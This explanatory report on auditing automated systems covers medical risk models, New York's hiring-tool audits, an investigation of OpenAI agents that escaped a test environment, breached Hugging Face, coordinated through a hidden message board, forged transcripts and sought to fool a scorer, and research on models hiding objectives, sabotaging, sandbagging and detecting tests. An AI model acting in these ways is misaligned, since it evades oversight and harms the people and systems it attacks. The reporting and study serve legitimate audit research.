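Black patients may cost less because poverty makes it harder to reach a doctor, because they trust the health system less, or because doctors treat them differently. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on each possibility but could not determine from their data how much each one contributed.

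The audit examined how people used the score. The hospital asked doctors to consider every patient above the 55th percentile, which gave them a chance to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, so the doctors' judgement made little difference. An auditor who looked only at the model would have had to accept the value of this human check without testing it.

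The researchers traced the bias to the manufacturer's choice of what to predict. The manufacturer replicated the result, which makes it very likely that this explanation was true of the system in use, and it was able to act on the finding. A patient whom the score had passed over received no explanation, however, and the paper would have told her only about averages, not about her own score. The researchers also named neither the manufacturer nor the hospital, although no confidentiality agreement limited what they could report, so the public could not learn from the paper who should be held accountable.

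### A sepsis model that missed most cases

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can kill within days, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a proprietary model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital. It compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Epic had reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, but the model scored 0.63 in Michigan.

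Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis. So about seven in eight alerts were false, and the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. Doctors had often begun treatment without its help. Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, so its alerts could have helped in about 7 per cent of all sepsis cases.

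The researchers were independent of Epic but not of the deployer, since they worked at the university whose hospital used the model. This was therefore not strictly an external audit. Their position probably helped, because a hospital's own researchers can obtain its records far more easily than an outsider can.

These figures showed that the model performed badly in Michigan, but not why. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) later listed three factors that may have contributed: the model used antibiotics as an input, Epic had checked it against outcomes that were not based on clinical criteria, and it did not transfer well between hospitals. The first would be a serious flaw, because an order for antibiotics often means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on such orders can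 look accurate by following the doctor. All three are plausible, but nobody isolated their effects as Obermeyer and colleagues isolated the effect of predicting costs.

Results from other hospitals make a simple explanation less likely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports external test results for the first version ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of the range Epic had claimed. A hospital that had read the Michigan study could still not have known how the model would perform on its own patients.

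Epic released a second version in 2022. The first version used a form of regression with fixed coefficients. The new one combines many decision trees, and each hospital adjusts it to its own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that Epic trained it on a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and his 2026 co-authors tested both versions on 227,091 stays in four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version did better at every site, but Epic had changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the local adjustment together, so it is impossible to tell from the improvement which of the original faults mattered most.

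Even the better figures depend on what the auditor chooses to measure:

| Measure | Result for the second version, across four health systems |
|---|---|
| Accuracy over a whole stay | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Accuracy of each score in predicting sepsis within four hours | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| Share of flagged stays that involved sepsis | 13% to 26% |
| Share of scores above the threshold that preceded sepsis within four hours | 2% to 4% |

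The last two rows use a threshold at which the model catches 60 per cent of cases over a whole stay. That threshold was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so the same score can trigger an alert at one hospital but not at another. Epic also recommended disregarding scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. This matches how Epic intends hospitals to use the model, but the accuracy figures leave out some of the patients who became ill fastest.

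If AI systems are compared with drugs, the Michigan study did much of what an audit should do. It tested the system in use on real patients and gave hospitals findings they could act on by raising the threshold, switching the model off or asking Epic for a better one. Many were slow to act. In August 2025, four years after the study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, according to figures Wong and colleagues obtained from Epic.

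The result is weaker by the five conditions, because "it misses two cases in three" does not answer a how or why question. A patient whose sepsis the model missed would learn that it often missed cases, but not why it missed hers. She would know that Epic had built the model, but it is less clear whether Epic or the hospital should answer for the failure, since hospitals commonly install such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

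### New York City's audits of hiring tools

In the medical cases, researchers chose what to investigate. Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, instead requires audits for bias. Employers may not use certain automated tools to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer may pay the auditor, but the auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the company that uses or sells it.

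The law's main measure is the impact ratio, which is the same comparison with the highest group's selection rate that the four-fifths rule uses. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the proportion of each group that scores above the median. Suppose a tool screened 1,000 applicants with these results:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
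|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 30 ÷ 30 = 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 84 | 28% | 28 ÷ 30 = 0.93 |
| Black men | 200 | 48 | 24% | 24 ÷ 30 = 0.80 |
| Black women | 100 | 18 | 18% | 18 ÷ 30 = 0.60 |

The city requires separate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined. Here, the ratio is 0.91 for all women compared with all men, and 0.75 for all Black applicants compared with all White ones. Only the combined ratios show how badly Black women did.

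An auditor can calculate all this from a spreadsheet without access to the model. This is the simplest form of group comparison, and it doesn't show whether the tool penalises gaps in employment, certain postcodes or something else. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.60 and go on using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. An employer with too little data of its own could in some circumstances rely on an audit that used other employers' data, but the published ratio might then not describe how the tool treats that employer's applicants.

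For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. These results do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides in the first instance whether its own tool does so. An outsider cannot tell an employer that concluded it was outside the law from one that ignored the law, since neither publishes anything.

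The city's enforcement did little to resolve this. A New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 found that the department responsible had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about these tools, three quarters were sent to the wrong place, so the small number of complaints is poor evidence that applicants were satisfied.

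Suppose one of the Black women in the table was among the 82 the tool rejected. If the employer complied, it told her at least ten business days beforehand that it would use an automated tool, and which qualifications or characteristics the tool would assess. She can ask what kind of data the tool collects, and she can look up the summary and find that the tool selects Black women at 60 per cent of the rate for White men. That figure might help a lawyer build a discrimination case. But she does not learn her score, what lowered it, or whether a person looked at her application.

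This audit was never meant to explain the tool, so it would be unfair to call it a failed explanation. It correctly answers a narrow question, at least for the data the auditor used, and the answer is public. The employer publishes the summary under its own name, so a rejected applicant knows whom to approach. But the audit doesn't give her a reason for her rejection, and the law does not oblige the auditor to look for one.

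### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when some of them broke out of their isolated test environment. They then breached Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know for about a week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It later invited in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

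Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They agreed on seven questions with the company: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI's own investigation. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been communicating without permission since May and compromised more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

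The researchers could not query the main model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. Unlike auditors with black-box access, they had extensive records of what the system had done but could not give it new inputs.

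#### What the records explained

The test, called ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used it this way.

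Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. According to METR, submitting it would have earned full marks. But agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version had no such scorer, but because they expected one, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

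This answers a why question, and the answer is surprising, because someone who knew only that the agents were cheating on a test would probably have assumed that they broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. OpenAI's figures support part of the account. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

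The investigation also shows how an explanation can depend on which records an auditor receives. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It invited the researchers back twice, and on the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a broader search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers learned only then that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many others, and not a stage in a project as they had thought. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes one of the three as saying that their understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" during that last visit. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they might have unknowingly published a less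 accurate account.

#### How far to trust the records

The agents had tampered with some of the evidence about themselves. They had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained clear examples. The researchers found small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases because a successful forgery would be hard to detect.

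The auditors picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that their records covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. That is good coverage for explaining a general pattern, but less reassuring to anyone looking for a single rare act.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the researchers used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself supplied about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. Perrigo (2026) drew attention to this dependence in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*. The researchers found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking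 description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second review by another instance suggested that the first review might have overstated the problem. The researchers found no evidence that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They checked what they could by hand and expected that other errors remained.

The investigators could not run the main model, so they could not test their explanation. Obermeyer and colleagues changed what a model predicted and found that the bias shrank. A similar test here would have been to give the agents only solvable tasks, or to tell them plainly how the scorer worked, and see whether the agents still attacked. In a LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a reader also criticized the lack of experiments. The explanation fits the records well,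 but it is based on those records rather than on experiments.

#### What only OpenAI could explain

OpenAI published its own account on the same day. The outside researchers had not seen it beforehand, and checking it was not part of their task. Some of the most important explanations therefore come from the company alone:

| Question | Answer | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked | The outside researchers and OpenAI |
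| How did they come to work together? | They found a shared store where they could leave messages | The outside researchers and OpenAI |
| Why were the models inclined to behave this way? | Training had reinforced similar cheating, and training for teamwork may have spread to other tasks | OpenAI |
| Why did nobody stop them sooner? | OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests | OpenAI |

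On the last point, OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also ran an experiment that the outsiders could not, testing a model with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. This setup could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. OpenAI's explanations may well be right, but readers have less reason to rely on them than on those that METR and Redwood examined.

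OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the outside report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and the researchers paraphrased others. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no fee, but they acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected judgement calls in the drafting, though they stood by their substantive conclusions.

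Critics gave more weight to these terms than the researchers did. Jackson and Ford credited OpenAI with bringing in respected outsiders, but objected that the company had decided who they were and what they saw. The researchers published embarrassing findings and described the limits of their own work in unusual detail, so one LessWrong commenter went too far in denying that the report was independent in any sense. Still, OpenAI controlled much of what an independent auditor should control. It had no legal duty to invite anyone, and according to Goyal and colleagues, the breach did not even trigger California's rule on reporting serious incidents.

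OpenAI has since required monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they can use tools in training or evaluation. After an alert of the most serious kind, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards. It said the outside assessment had informed its own analysis, but its internal investigation might have led to the same changes.

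Of the four cases, this one produced the fullest account of why a system acted as it did. The account of the incident is probably accurate, subject to the doubts about the records, and Hugging Face and the public both received it. Hugging Face can use it to prepare for similar attacks, but not to judge whether OpenAI's new safeguards would prevent one.

It is much less informative about who was responsible. OpenAI accepted that the incident should never have happened, and admitted that an internal team had already seen an agent using a message board in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know about the message board. OpenAI's public account does not identify the team or the leaders, and the outside researchers had agreed not to examine the safeguards those people were responsible for.

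## Language models that their own developers cannot fully explain

A software company with a secret credit model can solve the problem by showing the model to an auditor, but disclosure is not enough for a large language model. Such a model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using billions of weights set by training on an enormous collection of text. Its developer can read every weight, run the model as often as it likes and record every activation, but still has no complete account of how the model arrives at an answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes of such models on its research site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

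External auditors usually have even less information about a model than its developer does. Vadlamani and colleagues report that trusted third-party auditors typically get grey-box access and outside researchers only black-box access. More access would at best give them as much information as the developer has.

Suppose the bank replaces its credit model with a language model that reads the woman's whole application, including her bank statements and a covering letter, and writes the refusal letter itself. The refusal says that her debts are too high for her income, so she finally has a reason in plain language. To tell her whether it is the real reason, an auditor has to learn something about how the model reached its decision.

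### What interpretability research can explain

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the values inside a network represent and how they produce its output. They first studied single neurons and found that many seemed to have several unrelated functions. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. To separate these concepts, researchers trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, and studied that in place of the original.

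Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to explain models completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why the team has moved towards work that should help with safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the team has had more success with tools that translate activations into ordinary language. Anthropic now uses these tools for some of its monitoring of deployed models, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

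This retreat weakens explicability less than one might expect. According to Lindsey, investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation drove the decision. The refused applicant is asking much the same thing, and she does not need a complete account of the model's internal workings.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the translation tools, which uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation, a long list of numbers, into a description in words. The second copy receives only the description and must reconstruct the numbers from it. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

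This training does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, but they became more informative as it went on, and the researchers checked their main examples by other methods, such as varying the prompt. Some descriptions revealed a user's gender or occupation, which the model had inferred from context. An auditor might discover in this way that the bank's model had inferred the applicant's sex from her covering letter, even though the bank had deleted that field from the form. To establish whether her sex affected the refusal, the auditor would still have to change the letter, or the activation itself, and see whether the decision changed.

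Cammarata thinks a fuller account may be possible, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. They could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one early image model, but after ordinary improvements in architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, an auditor would still have to work out how a very large number of neurons combined to produce one loan refusal.

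Barez (2026) argues in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that current methods also rarely help people act on what they learn about a model. Barez proposes a system that would let experts in a field, such as loan officers, question a model's behaviour, get an explanation in terms they already use and order a correction, without knowing how AI works. For now, the proposal is a research agenda with eight open questions.

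### A model trained to hide its objective

Auditing methods are hard to judge on an ordinary language model because nobody knows what the auditor ought to find. Marks and colleagues addressed this difficulty in 2025 with an auditing game, in which one group of researchers gives a model a hidden problem and others try to discover it. The hidden problem in their model involved reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training roughly as human raters would. Reward models have systematic biases. According to Anthropic, the researchers trained the model to exploit those biases and to conceal that it was doing so, and four human teams then investigated it.

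*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed, the one Goyal and colleagues mention, could only query the model. The others had more access, including to the training data, which a developer can share without giving access to the model's internals. The game therefore does not show how much of the benefit came from looking inside the model.

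Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an agent that played the game many times. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts and tended to fix on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it.

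Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. The researchers had developed the agent on this same game, so it might do worse on a new one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested agents that used the team's text descriptions on a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than the alternatives and could succeed without the training data, which suggests that examining a model's internals can partly make up for not having that data.

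Auditors find it much easier to catch a model that has not learned to hide its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it, and on two harmless models. One person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the harmless models. The harmless models matter because an auditor who accused every model would also have caught all three saboteurs.

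*AuditBench* is the broadest of these tests. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each version of a language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They combined two ways of instilling each behaviour with two ways of discouraging confession, which produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

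| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Runs in which it identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model that wrote varied passages for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model that prompted the audited model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A second model that wrote varied openings for the audited model's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a general auditing program | 30.9% |
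| A change to the activations meant to make the audited model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not need access to the model's internals. Tools that did need it improved results with some models and slightly worsened them with others. One reason was noise, since the "honesty" adjustment often made a model report faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time pursuing them.

The best tool also depended on the hidden behaviour. Some models criticised proposals to regulate AI. Conversation alone revealed one version of this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 15 when the model was made to continue varied passages. Other models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No tool that examined the model's internals helped detect this, but prompting the model to write users' messages exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the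 invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

These rates overstate the auditor's ability, because the agent made ten guesses at the end of each run and the researchers counted a success if any was right. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the rates do not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. Average success ranged from 51.3 per cent to 22.2 per cent depending on how the researchers had made the models, and nobody knows which kind a commercial model resembles most.

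### A model's account of itself

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach relied heavily on such records. If the bank's model does the same, the auditor can compare this written reasoning with the letter the model sent the woman, though both could leave out what caused the refusal.

Mickens (2026) argues in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* that evidence of this kind can never be completely sound. A language model computes with activations and translates to and from language only at the beginning and end, losing something each time. Mickens applies the argument both to written reasoning and to tools that search activations for concepts people have named. The argument proves that a mismatch between the evidence and the computation is always possible, but an auditor also needs to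 know how common mismatches are.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before release, has measured how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models solved would take about 6 minutes. If this ability carries over to loan applications, the bank's model could settle many of them without the decisive step appearing in its written reasoning.

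AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Both tests measure what models can do, and AISI gave no figure for how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use. Developers have seen a similar trend. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

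Researchers can check a model's account of itself most directly when they have trained it to have a known behaviour. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) asked 14 of the *AuditBench* models questions such as what made them different from other assistants. On average, the models admitted their hidden behaviour in about 4 per cent of answers. Instructions that pressed harder for disclosure raised this to 7 per cent in one case and 22 per cent in another. Because the models had learned to hide these behaviours, the figures are weak evidence about ordinary models, but they show that an auditor cannot rely much on a model's denial.

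The researchers then trained a copy of the original model, without the hidden behaviour, to imitate each secretive model's answers to everyday questions. The copies learned the secret more readily than they learned to hide it. At their highest, the copies' rates of disclosing the behaviour averaged 16, 40 and 65 per cent of answers under the same three instructions. An AI auditor given three of a copy's answers named at least the general topic of the secret in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 38 per cent for the secretive model's answers. Removing every training example in which the behaviour was visible made no significant difference.

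This method gets past a model's denials without anyone having to read its activations, but the gains largely disappeared when the copy came from a different original model. An outside auditor would therefore probably need the developer's help. The method can also produce false confessions. When Prasanna and his co-authors repeated the procedure with a model that had no planted secret, the copy sometimes invented a goal when pressed to name one. An auditor who wanted a confession could have mistaken an invented goal, such as keeping users engaged, for a real one.

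The bank's auditor can check the explanation in the refusal letter by resubmitting the woman's application with lower debts. If the model still refuses, debt was at least not the whole reason. If it approves, the auditor has good evidence that debt mattered, although something else in the covering letter may have mattered too. Identifying it is harder than with a form, because a letter can be worded in countless ways and any change might affect the result.

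### What a model does when it suspects a test

An auditor of a recent language model cannot safely assume, as the auditor in the loan example could, that the model treats test inputs like real ones. Nanda and colleagues report that when Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 per cent. This happened because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a pattern in its activations associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

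An auditor limited to queries would have reported a rate of zero. The 8 per cent figure is also uncertain. The adjustment removed only part of the awareness, so the real rate could be higher, and changing a model's activations may affect its behaviour in other ways.

AISI found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not mean the model acted on that possibility, but AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, as 凤凰网 reports. The technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some changes came faster than AISI had expected.

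Counting how often a model mentions being tested may underestimate how often it believes it is being tested. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, text descriptions of the model's activations revealed cases in which it held this belief but did not say so. An auditor who read only the transcripts would have missed these cases.

Regulators have met this problem before. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. The company's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, but the effect on the evidence is similar. An auditor who sees a model behave badly in a test has found a real failure, although she should check that the model did not treat the scenario as fiction. Good behaviour shows her only how the model behaves when it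 may suspect a test.

More realistic tests reduce the difference. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, a digest of recent research, reports that replaying real conversations and simulating a model's deployment measure misbehaviour more accurately. The auditor needs the deployer's logs for this, just as O'Neil needs companies' historical data. She could then mix her altered applications with ones the bank has received, so that the model is less likely to treat them differently.

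### Proving that something is absent

Some claims about a model are harder to test than others. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, divide them as follows:

| Claim about the model | Tests of its behaviour | Evidence from its internals |
|---|---|---|
| Its bias or loss of robustness stays within limits | Sufficient | Not needed |
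| It has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| It has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| It does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

For the last two rows, they argue that a model that hides an objective throughout testing produces the same record as a model with no hidden objective. More tests of the same kind would not help, because both models would pass those too.

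Seth and Sankarapu define the "audit gap" as the difference between the level of access a law or guideline's evidence requires and the level independent evaluators can usually get. They estimate both levels on a five-step scale that starts with behaviour alone. None of their seven main examples allowed evaluators to check every claim. Singapore's AI Verify came closest, because many of its claims concern measurable behaviour. California's SB-53 did worst, because it covers catastrophic risks that evaluators would need much deeper access to check. These ratings depend partly on judgement, and they checked only 4 of the 21 documents in their full list against the original legal texts.

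The first two rows of their table are less certain than they appear. A test can establish limits on a model's bias only if the model behaves the same way outside the test, and the *AuditBench* model that treated Anthropic's researchers more favourably did not. A model that fails a test may still have the capability being tested, although a single success is enough to prove that it does. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game in which auditors with black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed. Seth and Sankarapu accept this point about capabilities, and include limits on catastrophic ones among the claims that testing cannot verify.

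The last two rows need a qualification too, because not every model with a secret hides it perfectly. Let *p* be the probability, before an audit, that a model has a hidden objective, and *d* the chance that the audit would find the objective if it were there. If the audit finds nothing, and would never have accused a harmless model, the probability falls to:

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

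Suppose *p* is 10 per cent:

| Chance that the audit would find the objective | Probability of a hidden objective after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 22% | 8.0% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

Seth and Sankarapu's argument applies to the first row, where the model hides its objective perfectly and a clean result is no evidence that the objective is absent. The second and third rows use roughly the average success rate on the hardest *AuditBench* models and the overall rate of the best tool. In both, a clean result is real evidence, though well short of proof. The auditor does not know which row applies, because the *AuditBench* rates come from behaviours that researchers planted in versions of a single model, and a commercial model that acquired an objective by accident might hide it better or worse.

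Evidence from a model's internals faces the same difficulty. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes trained to read activations caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. That would put the auditor near the bottom row. But probes learn from examples of deception, and Goyal and colleagues' probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training examples. A probe that finds nothing therefore rules out only the kinds of deception it can recognise. A complete account of the model's mechanism would establish that deception is absent, just as a programmer can confirm from readable code that it never uses a postcode. The teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from seeking such an account.

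The strongest objection to their proposal, Seth and Sankarapu write, is that it could replace one kind of weak assurance with another. They respond by combining several kinds of evidence. In the pilot they propose, a developer would claim that its model reliably does something in a given context, such as refusing detailed help with biological weapons. It would support the claim with:

- a probe that detects such requests from the activations,
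- an experiment showing that refusals fall when someone disables particular components, and
- a comparison showing that this mechanism emerged during safety training.

An independent verifier would repeat the work in a secure computing environment that keeps the weights sealed, and publish the result whether or not it supported the developer. Parts of this are possible for models with up to about 70 billion parameters, but the full procedure is not yet practical for the largest models.

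Agreement between three methods would be better evidence than any one of them. But the pilot tests something the model does, and it excludes claims that a verifier cannot check against a set of test cases. "The model has no hidden objective" is probably one of these claims, so the pilot would not supply the evidence required by the last two rows of Seth and Sankarapu's table. They also say they would change their minds if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model. The *AuditBench* results are a small step in that direction, since the best tools used only behaviour, but getting one guess in ten right in 58 per cent of runs is not routine detection.

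If the pilot fails, they want governments to narrow the claims that developers have to prove. An auditor can already narrow the claims in her own report by stating which planted objectives her methods found in test models, how often they missed one or flagged a harmless model, and that they found none in the model she audited.

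## Whether an audit can meet a legal right to an explanation

Some people have a legal right to know why an automated system counted against them. In the European Union, the right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and from the AI Act of 2024. In the United States, credit law requires lenders to give reasons. None of these rules lets companies substitute an audit for an explanation, but an auditor might be able to write the explanation or check that it is true.

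### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, identified in court papers as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. Her attempt to find out why reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on the case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

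Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person give her view, contest the result and have a human intervene. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

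CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her that information. The company challenged the order in court. It argued that it owed her nothing more because of a trade secret. It had already sent her a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had counted equally. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not let CK understand how the company had arrived at her score. The decision became final, but the company told her nothing more. When she asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city replied that the company had done enough.

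CK then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what the company should hand over. It appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex,
- the mathematical formula,
- the value she had received for each factor, and
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

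The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could verify the rest.

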